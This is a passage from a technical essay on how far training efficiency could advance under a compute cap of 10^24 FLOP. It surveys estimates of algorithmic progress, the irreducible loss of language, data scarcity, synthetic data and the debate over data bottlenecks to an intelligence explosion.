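This accounting omits post-training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to about a 10× increase in pre-training compute. That gain came after the period they studied, and it uses more compute each time the model answers a question. The gain may also depend on scale, because reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, and Forethought reports that small models plateau well below large ones. However, nobody has measured how the gain varies with training FLOP, and Forethought calls the question deeply uncertain.

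Gundlach and colleagues' other big omission is better data. They ran no experiments on datasets, but Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) attributes most of the gains to data. Ho thinks that data and scale both matter but isn't sure that either accounts for the full gains. He also notes that capabilities have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if gains come mainly from scaling up old ideas.

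Ho's clearest counterexample is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open model from 2025 that took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on MMLU. From this and similar comparisons, he infers an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year. Over five years that compounds to between about 30× and 3,000×, and even the low end is several times the 2.7× that the ablations and mixture of experts can explain. However, a small recent model may have learned from text written by larger ones, in which case its own training budget leaves out some of the compute behind its ability.

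### Why the yearly rates disagree

Published rates of efficiency gain range from about 1.6× to 60× a year. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things, as the table shows. The last column gives the time each rate would take to produce a hundredfold gain.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Years to 100× |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | benchmark scores of small models trained with public methods and data, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 10 |
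| Gundlach and colleagues | gains explained by known algorithms at the compute frontier, 2012–2023 | 2.23× | 6 |
| Ho and colleagues | compute needed for a given loss, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training | 10× (2× to 50×) | 2 |
| MIRI | compute needed to catch up with an existing capability, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 1.1 to 1.7 |

Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to published language models and assumed that efficiency depends only on the date. The language models were also getting bigger, so the fit attributes gains from scale to time. They also assumed that every developer had equally good software at any date. Parker Whitfill, an economist, has argued that this could bias the result badly in either direction, and Ho accepts that the true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

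MIRI's rate applies only to catching up, which is easier than advancing the frontier. A developer who is catching up knows the goal can be reached and can often train on the stronger model's output. Ho gives an old example, DistilBERT, which took 3% of the training compute of the model it learned from and kept 97% of that model's performance. Developers can't use this method to reach a capability that no model has yet.

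Ho's estimate of 10× a year is a personal judgement that he says could change from day to day. Over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, that rate implies an efficiency gain of about a million times. He finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two models' algorithms are, and suggests better data and scale-dependence as possible explanations.

The lowest rate comes from the experiment closest to a fixed budget. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* paired a representative public training method from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public dataset from each year, and trained small models on the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. It scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. The newest method alone gave a 3.7× gain and the newest dataset alone gave 12×. Together they gave 1.57× a year, which compounds to about 15× over six years, much less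 than the 44× from multiplying the two separate gains. Like the ablations, this result is a reason to be careful with ceiling estimates that multiply many separate gains.

That rate could still be too low for a cap of 10^24 FLOP. The experiment left out synthetic data, expert-written data and post-training, and its models were far too small to show gains that appear only in large runs. The paper also suggests that careful data filtering may matter less for large models, which would make the rate too high. The experiment is good evidence that public pre-training methods improved slowly at small scale, but much weaker evidence about what a frontier developer could do with 10^24 FLOP.

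### Tests with a fixed target

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model on eight H100 chips, as fast as possible, to a loss of 3.28 on a standard set of web text. Contestants cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under three minutes by mid-2025, a gain of more than 15×. This is weaker evidence of fast progress on small budgets than it looks, because the first entry was close to a 2019 design, so contestants could start by adding improvements that others had already found. The contest also rewards speed, not lower FLOP use. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that one update to the programming library in 2024 made training 9% faster.

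A second comparison roughly separates these effects. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a compact open-source system for training a chatbot, can train a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for about $73. OpenAI's original training run in 2019 cost about $43,000, roughly 600 times as much. The essay's rough split is 6× from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from optimizations, 5× from better learning algorithms and 8× from better data. This split is a guess, made to check whether the essay's other estimates are plausible. If it's about right, only the algorithms and data reduced the FLOP required, by a combined 40× over seven years, or about 1.7× a year. This is close to the 1.57× a year from the experiment with public methods and datasets.

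Both tests measure progress towards a fixed result, not gains from a fixed budget, and both targets are far below what current models can do.

### Searching for better algorithms under a cap

Past gains may also understate what a fixed budget allows if the next important algorithm is still to be found. When MIT FutureTech presented the paper online, one reader took it as strong evidence that progress from software alone would be slow. Another argued instead that if two changes produced 91% of the gains, nobody can say what a third would do. The first reader's inference is sound for the small improvements that researchers find every year. It is much weaker for a new architecture, and two cases are too few to estimate how often one appears.

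A cap could make such a discovery harder. In a carefully tuned comparison, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was only about 6× to 8× at 10^15 FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that some improvements might look harmful in small experiments. Sanderson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested several methods on two sizes of a small model. The methods they had classed as dependent on compute made the smaller model worse and only matched the baseline on the larger one. The methods they had classed as independent of compute gave a combined gain of up to 3.5×, so they conclude that limits on hardware would slow progress but not stop it. Some of those methods would not help under a FLOP cap, though. FlashAttention, for example, saves time and memory but doesn't reduce the number of operations.

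Estimates of the compute used to develop recent algorithms suggest that much of this research could continue under a compute cap. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two large models from 2024, use at least 36 pre-training innovations. By rough estimates, about half of these could still have been developed if no project could use more operations than GPT-2's training run, or more hardware than eight H100 chips. Among the innovations that took significant resources, however, the requirements have doubled each year. This count also treats a minor adjustment and a new architecture as equal, although Gundlach and colleagues found that a few changes produce most of the gain.

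The most valuable of those changes took little compute to find. By Sanderson and colleagues' figures, the larger of the two original transformers took about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to train, roughly 1/40,000 of a 10^24 FLOP cap. The Chinchilla correction took much more compute to find because it required hundreds of runs, but none of them had to exceed 10^24 FLOP. A cap on each run would have permitted both discoveries, whereas a cap on a developer's total compute might have delayed the second.

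Forethought describes a scenario in which each increase in compute makes new algorithms useful that had no visible benefit with less compute. A cap would put the algorithms that need more compute out of reach, but a developer who may not train above 10^24 FLOP would have no use for an algorithm that only helps at 10^27. Researchers could still look for algorithms that help below 10^24 FLOP, but they have been doing so for years with far larger budgets than a cap would leave them, so they may already have found the large gains that are easy to find.

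## Irreducible loss as a floor

No algorithm can train a model below the irreducible loss. The 2022 scaling law puts this floor at about 1.7 nats per token. By that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is only 0.20 nats above the floor and has little room left to improve. The estimate comes from a fitted curve, though, so the true floor may be different.

### Why some loss is irreducible

Suppose that at some point in a text, the next token y has true probability p(y) and a model gives it probability q(y). The model's average loss at that point is

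−Σ p(y) ln q(y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) + Σ p(y) ln [p(y)/q(y)]

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the next token and depends only on the text. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. Averaging the two sums over the whole text gives the irreducible and reducible loss, respectively. Training changes only q, so it can reduce only the divergence.

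If every tenth symbol in a text records a fair coin flip and a simple rule fixes the other nine, an ideal predictor is certain of the nine and gives each side of the coin a probability of 1/2. It loses ln 2 = 0.693 nats on each flip and nothing on the other symbols, so the floor is 0.069 nats per symbol. A model that gives the correct symbol a probability of 90% on the nine and gives heads 60% on the flip has a loss of 0.166 nats per symbol. Of this, 0.069 comes from the coin's entropy, 0.095 from uncertainty about the rule and 0.002 from the wrong odds on the coin. More training can remove the last two components.

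The floor also depends on how much text the predictor can see. If the flips repeat in the same order every thousand symbols, a model with a window of 500 symbols still has a floor of 0.069, but a model with a window of 2,000 can copy each flip from its last appearance and get close to zero. If the flips instead come from a pseudorandom generator, anyone who knows the generator and its starting value can predict them all, but a language model would almost certainly never work them out. Its loss would level off at 0.069, and fitting a curve to its training runs would give that value as the floor.

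### Floors from fitted curves

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret their constant, 1.69, as the "entropy of natural text". *Chinchilla Scaling*, an Epoch AI re-analysis by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), raised this floor to 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. It used 240 of the original runs, which the researchers recovered from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. One of the original team's lead authors later explained the discrepancy: the team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made their fitting program stop too early. At 10^26 FLOP the original formula predicts a loss of 1.80, which is below the corrected floor and therefore unreachable on any budget if the corrected fit is right.

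Both fits assume the same shape of curve. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a program starts from 4,500 combinations of initial values and keeps the best result. That single result doesn't show how many other values of the floor would fit nearly as well.

A fitted curve of a different shape may have no floor. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) fitted curves to the loss of models of images, video, mathematics and language. The fits for images and video needed a constant term, which acts as the floor. The language results, which came from GPT-3 and smaller models of the same kind, followed a power law without one, and the researchers concluded that they couldn't yet estimate the entropy of language.

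A fitted loss curve can have a nonzero floor even when the true entropy is zero. Henighan and colleagues trained models on computer-generated maths problems, each with one right answer, so the answer has no entropy. On problems harder than those in training, the fits still gave floors of 0.14 nats per token when the team varied compute and 0.28 when it varied model size. These floors presumably reflect a failure to generalise.

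*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) also reports that scaling curves fitted much worse without an irreducible term. This is surprising because an autoencoder learns to compress a signal and rebuild it, and a large enough one can rebuild it perfectly. One possible explanation is that the signal mixes parts with different amounts of structure, and the least structured parts improve so slowly that their improvement is invisible over a limited range of compute. If text behaves the same way, the constant fitted to its loss curves overestimates the irreducible loss.

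### Direct estimates of the entropy of English

Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English in 1951 by asking people to guess a text one letter at a time. More predictable text takes fewer guesses. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) gives his bounds as 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter over 100-letter sequences (one bit is 0.693 nats). It also cites a later estimate of 1.46 bits, which Teahan and Cleary obtained with data compression.

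Language models make it possible to repeat the guessing game on far more text. On average, a model's loss on text outside its training data can't be lower than the entropy of that text, so each such measurement gives an upper bound on the floor. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a bound of 2.56 nats per token.

An upper bound can't show how much lower the floor is. One attempt to measure the gap, *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (2018), estimated the entropy from the statistics of short word sequences. The best models of the time had a loss of about 4.55 bits per word, at least 0.89 bits above the estimated limit.

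Longer contexts lower the estimates, as in the coin-flip text. Shannon thought that entropy levelled off at about 100 letters of context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, tested this with four open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. On web pages and Wikipedia, the loss was still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters, though on poetry it seemed to level off. Their results are consistent with an old conjecture that the entropy per character falls to zero as texts grow longer. A floor fitted to models with a short context window may therefore be too high for models with a long one.

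In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) estimate the floor at 0.317 nats per byte (a byte is about one character of English), with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. They tested open models on web pages from an August 2026 crawl, to reduce the chance that the models had already seen the text. This estimate too relies on fitted curves, and they call that reliance the most important limitation of their results.

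The table converts these figures to bits per character, assuming 4 to 5 characters per token where necessary.

| Estimate | Method | Bits per character |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shannon | people guessing letters | 0.6–1.3 |
| Teahan and Cleary | data compression | 1.46 |
| *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* | loss of a language model (upper bound) | 0.74–0.92 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | fitted curve | 0.52–0.66 |
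| Hoffmann and colleagues | fitted curve | 0.49–0.61 |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | fitted curves, recent web text | 0.38–0.48 |

The conversion is necessary because a floor in nats per token depends on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. A tokeniser that put 25% more characters in each token would raise the floor for the same text from 1.69 to 2.11 nats per token.

Loss depends on the mix of text, whatever unit it is measured in. Hoffmann and colleagues measured Chinchilla's loss at 0.34 bits per byte on computer code, 0.48 on court opinions, 0.67 on web pages and 1.03 on chat logs. On equal parts of code and web pages, Chinchilla's loss would be 0.50, a quarter lower than on web pages alone. Its loss on court opinions is below Shannon's lower bound, which he estimated from ordinary prose with much shorter contexts.

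If the latest estimate of the floor is about right, models have more room to improve than the 2022 constants imply. The largest model in Delphi, an open series, has 9.7 billion parameters and was trained on 160 billion tokens, using a little under 10^22 FLOP. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured its loss on the recent web pages at 0.446 nats per byte. Their range of estimates for the floor implies that 25% to 42% of that loss is reducible. The 2022 formula gives 20% for a model of the same size trained on the same amount of data. The comparison is rough because Delphi's training text included code and mathematics as well as web pages.

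### What the floor limits

The floor limits how well a model can predict one fixed kind of text, but not how little compute it needs to reach that limit. A programmer who knows the rule behind the coin-flip text can write an ideal predictor in a few lines, with no training. A poor learning algorithm might need 10^24 FLOP to reach the same floor of 0.069 nats. How close a developer can get to the floor on a fixed budget depends on the efficiency ceiling.

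The floor also changes when a developer changes the training text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states formally that adding parameters and data leaves the floor unchanged, because the floor depends only on the task. If a task requires a loss below its floor, the only remedy is to redefine the task, which AI developers do whenever they filter their data or add a new kind of text. A lower floor doesn't mean a better model, though. Text that repeats one sentence forever has a floor of almost zero, and a model learns nothing useful from it.

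Reinforcement learning replaces the objective. The model attempts a task, such as proving a theorem or fixing a bug, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. The limit is then the best achievable success rate, which doesn't directly depend on how unpredictable human writing is. In chess, for example, nobody can predict every move of a human player, because people choose different moves in the same position, but this doesn't limit how well a program can play.

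### Rare skills and small differences in loss

A model close to the floor could still lack important abilities if those abilities affect few tokens. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a digit in the answer to a sum. A model that can't do arithmetic has to guess among ten digits, so its loss on each of these tokens is ln 10 = 2.3 nats, while a model that can do arithmetic has almost no loss on them. Averaged over all the text, learning arithmetic lowers the loss by 0.00023 nats per token. The reducible loss at 10^24 FLOP is more than 800 times larger, so a model trained with that much compute could lack more than 800 separate skills that each affect the loss as little as arithmetic does.

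*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a theory of the scaling law. It proposes that models learn discrete skills, starting with those needed most often in the text. In a simple version from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the loss is the combined frequency of the skills a model hasn't learned. If the frequency of the i-th most common skill is proportional to 1/i^(1+a), the loss left after n skills is roughly proportional to 1/n^a. The average loss then falls smoothly even though individual abilities appear suddenly.

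The theory implies that a model could have very little reducible loss left and still lack most of the skills in its training text. If the number of skills grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the exponent a equals the scaling law's exponent for model size, about 0.34. Halving the reducible loss then requires nearly eight times as many skills.

The evidence for the theory is suggestive. Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on toy datasets and tentatively found that skills in real language models occur at roughly the frequencies the theory predicts. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found sudden improvements that the average loss had hidden. But a sudden improvement on a task doesn't prove that the model gained one new skill, because several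 partial skills may have combined to produce it.

An experiment with images supports this more directly. Henighan and colleagues trained models to generate 32 × 32 pixel pictures, then trained them further to recognise what a picture shows. Recognition kept improving with model size along a power law, even after the loss on generating pictures had flattened near its floor. This is plausible because choosing one of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, the standard test they used, takes at most ln 1000 = 6.9 nats, while the irreducible loss on a picture of that size is about 6,800 nats. The effect may be weaker in text, where less of the loss comes from details as unimportant as the exact shade of a pixel.

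The remaining loss could also come mostly from trivia. Learning the birthdays of eight times as many obscure people would lower the loss without making a model much more capable. The theory counts skills by frequency, not usefulness, so it can't show how much more capable a model would become by eliminating the last tenth of a nat.

A developer on a fixed budget can make a rare but useful skill more common in the training text. In the arithmetic example, if the share of answer digits rose from one token in 10,000 to one in 100, learning arithmetic would lower the loss by 0.023 nats per token instead of 0.00023. The model would probably learn it much sooner, with no increase in FLOP. The loss curve for the original text would not show this gain, and the new text would have a different floor.

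### Testing whether models are near the floor

A model's own uncertainty can't be used to tell how close its loss is to the irreducible floor. In a calibrated model, tokens given a probability of 70% turn up 70% of the time, and the average uncertainty equals the loss however much the model has left to learn. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that a model that ignores context and predicts each token's overall frequency is perfectly calibrated, even though it predicts very badly. They found that 45 open models were already close to calibrated, since correcting their probabilities lowered the loss by less than 0.34%. Scheibner and colleagues found that uncertainty and loss agreed closely at long contexts in three of their four models, but rightly did not take this as proof that the models were near the true distribution.

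Combining several models gives a lower bound on the reducible loss without requiring an estimate of the floor. Models trained from different random starting points make somewhat different errors, and averaging their predictions cancels some of them. Any loss this removes must have been reducible. Averaging the predictions of three versions of the largest Delphi model lowered the loss from 0.446 to 0.435 nats per byte, so at least 2.4% of the original loss was reducible. The true share is probably much higher, because averaging can't remove errors that all the models have in common. A frontier developer could run the same test, but would have to pay for the training run several times.

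Text with a known entropy would be easier to use. The answer to a sum has zero entropy given the question, so any loss on its digits is reducible. Researchers could also train models of several sizes on coin-flip text and check whether the usual fitting procedure gives an irreducible loss of 0.069. If it gives a different value, its estimates for English deserve little trust.

To test whether models are near the loss floor for ordinary text, developers would need to report losses per byte on pages written after training, at several context lengths and over many orders of magnitude of compute. Researchers could then fit curves with and without a floor to the smaller runs and see which predicted the largest runs better. If the fitted floor kept dropping as larger runs were added, the models would not be near it. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) notes that the standard formula makes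 all splits between model size and data about equally good at very large budgets, so if the split stopped mattering, that would be another sign of a nearby floor. The same models would also need to be tested on rare and difficult skills, in case their abilities kept improving after the loss had flattened, as happened in image recognition.

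## Limits set by data

Under a low compute cap, a developer would run out of compute long before running out of text. A common rule of thumb, based on the results of Hoffmann and colleagues, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so D = 20N. Putting this into C = 6ND gives C = 120N². At 10^24 FLOP, N comes to about 91 billion parameters and D to about 1.8 trillion tokens. (Their fitted formula favours a smaller model and 3.2 trillion tokens, which makes little difference here.)

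### How long public text would last

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, and estimated that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens. They then assumed that 10% to 40% of web text is worth using after duplicates are removed, and adjusted the total upward because a model can train on the same text several times.

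Under the 20-to-1 rule, N = D/20, so a training run that uses D tokens of text needs compute C = 0.3D². The table shows the compute at which a run would use up several bodies of text. The size of DCLM-Baseline, an open dataset of heavily filtered web pages, comes from *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026). The figure for Qwen 2.5, a Chinese open model, comes from *Facts Fade Fast* (2025), and the rest are from Villalobos and colleagues.

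| Text | Tokens | Training run that would use it up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A run at the cap | 1.8 trillion | 10^24 FLOP |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 trillion | 4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Qwen 2.5's training set | up to 18 trillion | 10^26 FLOP |
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 trillion | 5 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Usable public text | 300 trillion | 3 × 10^28 FLOP |
| Indexed web, unfiltered | 510 trillion | 8 × 10^28 FLOP |

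A training run at the cap of 10^24 FLOP would use about 0.6% of the usable stock of 300 trillion tokens, or 2% if the lowest estimate of the stock is right. A developer could train a smaller model on more text, but a model trained on the whole 300 trillion tokens within the cap could have only about 560 million parameters.

Scarcity could still matter for the best text. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) estimates that all academic articles contain about 1 trillion tokens and public code contains 0.78 trillion. A developer training only on these two sources would have just enough tokens for one run at the cap.

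For most purposes, a capped run is limited by how much the model learns from each token. If better text makes every token worth k ordinary ones, the data term in the scaling law becomes B/(kD)^β. Since 6N(kD) = kC, the lowest loss the developer can reach is the one that ordinary text would give with k times the compute. This assumes that k is the same at every scale and that the better text has the same loss floor. Better data can therefore bring training closer to the efficiency ceiling, by an amount that depends on how large k can get.

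### What an example can teach

A learner cannot get more information from its examples than they contain. Suppose someone secretly chooses some of 1,000 switches, and the learner must work out which ones. Each example gives a random on/off setting of all the switches, with an answer showing whether the number of chosen switches that are on is odd or even. There are 2^1000 possible choices, so identifying the right one takes 1,000 bits. Each answer supplies at most one bit, so the learner needs at least 1,000 examples. If a random 10% of the answers are wrong, each answer supplies at most about 0.53 bits, and the minimum rises to about 1,900 examples.

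A sample-complexity lower bound is a proof that every learner needs at least a certain number of examples. One general bound uses the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that a set of candidate rules can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is d, guaranteeing an error rate below ε takes a number of random examples roughly proportional to d/ε.

Examples can contain enough information to determine an answer even when no known method can find it in a practical amount of time. Suppose each example gives the on/off settings of 1,000 switches and says whether an odd or even number of a hidden, chosen set are on. If all the answers are correct, ordinary algebra can identify the chosen switches from slightly more than 1,000 examples. If 10% are wrong, a few thousand examples still determine the choice, but every known method that uses so few would take an astronomically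 long time. The known faster algorithms need vastly more examples and are still impractical for 1,000 switches. Nobody has proved that a fast algorithm using few examples is impossible.

These bounds leave a lot of room to train language models more efficiently. At 1.9 nats per token, 1.8 trillion tokens carry about 5 trillion bits, more than three times what 91 billion parameters could store at 16 bits each, though much of that information is detail that doesn't help to predict other text. The VC bound applies to learning the hardest rule in the set from randomly drawn examples, but a developer can choose the examples.

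A learner that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose it has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1. With n random examples, the remaining uncertainty is roughly 1/n, so it needs about 1,000 examples to get within a thousandth. If it can test the midpoint of the remaining range each time, the uncertainty halves with every example, and ten are enough.

### Choosing better text

In 2022, Ben Sorscher and colleagues studied pruning, which means discarding the less useful examples before training. In their simple mathematical model, error falls as a power law in the number of training examples when those examples are chosen at random. It can fall exponentially if the examples are ranked ideally and a larger share is discarded as the pool grows. Pruning also beat power-law scaling in some of their experiments with image classifiers. But most existing ranking methods did poorly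 on ImageNet, and the team could discard only about 20% of it without losing accuracy.

Pruning web text has helped, but the gains have been far from exponential. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Marion and colleagues, who took web text that had already been through ordinary filtering and ranked it by how well a language model predicted it. They got the best result by keeping half of the filtered text, or about 10% of the original. In the small public experiments on data progress, six years of better datasets were worth a factor of 12, and only part of that came from filtering.

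Mohri and colleagues found that filtering stops helping once compute is plentiful enough. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions of it and trained models of different sizes on each. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered text looked unlikely to beat four of the five filtered versions, however long training continued. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered text did best after enough passes over the data. Large models even benefited from extra documents with their words in random order, presumably because related words still appeared together.

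The small sample partly explains this result. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the text, or about 14 million tokens, so a long training run had to repeat them hundreds of times. On larger samples, unfiltered text needed more compute to outperform filtered text. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the 240 trillion tokens of an archive of Common Crawl and estimated that unfiltered text would overtake a standard filtered version at around 10^30 FLOP. That is a million times the 10^24 FLOP cap, so a capped developer should keep filtering even if the extrapolation is badly wrong.

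### Repeating and rewriting text

A developer who has run out of good text can train on it again. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), a 2023 study found that training on the same text up to four times was nearly as good as training on new text, after which the benefit fell quickly.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured how this changes with model size. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion fresh tokens, then added repeated or paraphrased text. Their formula extends the usual scaling law:

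L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

D′ is the number of added tokens, and η is the value of each relative to a fresh token, from 0 to 1. As D′ grows, η falls, so the total benefit levels off. For a model with 600 million parameters and 20 fresh tokens per parameter, the fitted constants imply that unlimited repetition is worth at most four more sets of fresh text. The limit is about two sets for 3 billion parameters and about half a set for the 91 billion parameters of a capped run. The last figure extends the fit to a model 150 times larger than any trained for the study, so only the direction of the trend deserves much trust.

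Training on a repeated token takes as much compute as training on a fresh one, so under a fixed compute budget, repetition makes sense only if the remaining fresh text is considerably worse. For the 600-million-parameter model, three extra passes over a dataset are worth about as much as 2.1 datasets of fresh text, so each repeated token is worth about 0.7 fresh ones. Repeating good text would therefore be better than using new text that taught the model less than 70% as much per token. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* also cites work that got much more from limited text by training several models together and limiting how much they memorised. That work assumes spare compute, which a developer with a fixed budget doesn't have.

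Synthetic data, which is text written by a model, could increase how much a model learns from each token. Qin and colleagues cite one experiment in which rephrasing web pages into cleaner styles made training about three times faster, and another in which a mixture with about 30% rephrased text made it five to ten times faster. In their own experiments, paraphrases beat repetition for the smallest models, but the benefit shrank so quickly with model size that, by the formula, paraphrases are nearly worthless above 7 billion parameters. This may be because a model with only 1.7 billion parameters wrote the paraphrases, and a larger model may have had little to learn from them.

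A rewritten page contains no more information than the original page plus what the writer already knew, but it can save the reader a lot of work. In the switch puzzle with wrong answers, someone who knows the chosen switches can list them in 1,000 bits, so the learner doesn't have to search for them. Similarly, a worked solution to a maths problem lets a model learn a method it might never have found from the answers alone.

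Generating text with a teacher model also takes compute, which Qin and colleagues did not count. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on it. A teacher with 1.7 billion parameters therefore uses less than 1% of the compute needed to train a 91-billion-parameter model on the same token. If the teacher is as large as the student and the cap counts generation, generating all the training text takes a quarter of the budget. To make up for this, the student would have to learn a third more from each generated token than from an ordinary one. A developer could also use a large model from before the cap, whose training would not count, so some of the compute used before the cap would still benefit new models.

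Epoch AI thinks the strongest argument that better data explains recent efficiency gains comes from synthetic data and distillation (training one model on another's output). But some of the studies it reviewed tried to exclude models trained this way and still found very fast progress, so synthetic data probably isn't the whole explanation.

### Learning from experience

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own data by attempting tasks. The supply has no obvious limit, but every attempt uses compute.

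Suppose a model with 91 billion parameters writes 10,000 tokens to solve a problem and then trains on the attempt. At two operations per parameter to generate each token and six to train on it, the attempt takes about 7 × 10^15 FLOP. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which is enough for about 14 million attempts. If the only feedback is success or failure, each attempt supplies at most one bit, so the total is at most 14 million bits, compared with the 5 trillion bits in the text of a capped run. On tasks that the model solves 1% of the time, each result supplies about 0.08 bits on average.

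Even so, a few bits of feedback can be very useful if the model already has most of the ability and only has to learn when to use it. A developer can also get more feedback from each attempt, for example by using error messages or grading every step. Forethought expects step-by-step grading to bring a large one-time increase in data.

Training experience is easiest to generate when a computer can run the task and check the result. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, contrasts AlphaZero, which mastered chess in four hours by playing itself, with self-driving cars, which have taken decades because each round of testing has to be safe. Environments for training on office work fall in between. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds them for AI developers, told Transformer that a shortage of human experts limits how quickly the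 company can make good ones.

### Whether data would stop software progress

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of data would slow self-improving AI but would not stop its progress from accelerating. Software progress, in this argument, means getting the same capability from less compute and less data, so it doesn't need a growing supply of text. Researchers can also reuse the same data in many experiments. The token calculation supports this argument, since a fixed compute budget also limits how much text a model can train on.

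Forethought gives more weight to data quality. Developers have improved their data largely by filtering it and by paying experts for better examples, and both methods draw on what people already know. Once AI passes the best human experts, it will have to construct better examples itself, perhaps by thinking for a long time about each one. New techniques raise a similar problem. Current models learned about the transformer from millions of human-written explanations and programs, and no comparable material will exist for whatever replaces it.

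Forethought expects these problems to slow each step of progress by about the same proportion. If two successive steps would have taken four months and one month, they might instead take six months and six weeks, so the second would still be much faster. Forethought would be surprised if the whole process took more than twice as long.

The equal slowdown is the weakest part of this argument. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, which is why AI can produce training data beyond its own level in mathematics and programming. But if checking gets harder as the work gets more advanced, later steps would slow down more than earlier ones. Under a cap, the compute used to make better examples might also count against the budget. Forethought concedes that holding training compute constant might halve the speed of software progress, which would halve the return to research, r. Davidson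 and Houlden's median for r would then fall from 1.2 to 0.6, too low for progress to accelerate. Forethought classes this as a compute bottleneck, but the effect is the same for a developer under a cap.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, had already made a different objection in May. In *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, Reed (2026) argues that the data needed for most jobs doesn't exist, so learning more from each example can't help. The internet has plenty of advice on running a company but few step-by-step records of anyone doing it. He suggests that training on that advice is like trying to learn chess from commentary without seeing the games. Programming is an exception because the code is the work itself.

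Reed also doubts that AI could simulate the missing experience, because it couldn't check its simulations against reality. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs. In markets, some of the information doesn't exist until customers respond to a real product.

Forethought answers such objections by arguing that AI could first discover a better learning algorithm on digital tasks and then apply it elsewhere. For example, the algorithm behind AlphaZero can learn both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. If the new algorithm learned as efficiently as people do, AI would need much less experience of each job. A thousand workers recording themselves for four months would supply about 300 years of experience. Reed argues against the general idea, saying that nobody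 could tell which learning algorithm was best without testing them on a varied set of real problems.

AlphaZero is good evidence that learning algorithms can transfer between tasks, but chess and Go have exact rules and instant results. Forethought's proposal to test new algorithms on very different kinds of digital work, and on a few real jobs, would partly answer Reed's objection. Forethought also acknowledges that it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved so far. Reed says that his claim about the data that companies have is partly a guess.

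The two sides disagree mostly about speed. Reed expects AI to gain the missing skills through years of use in the real economy, which a compute cap would not prevent. If he is right, a capped developer could keep improving its models over that time as records of real work accumulated. However, if companies kept those records private, some developers could gain a lasting advantage.

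## Human learning as a yardstick for efficiency

A person can become an expert on far less text than a language model needs, and perhaps on less computation too. The estimate of 10^24 FLOP for a lifetime of learning assumes that the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for thirty years, or about 10^9 seconds. Nearly all the uncertainty in this estimate comes from the brain's speed.

### How much the brain computes

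The speed estimate comes largely from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He put most weight on modelling the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do, and found estimates of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. The brain has about 10^14 synapses (connections between neurons), so 10^15 FLOP/s is about ten operations per synapse per second.

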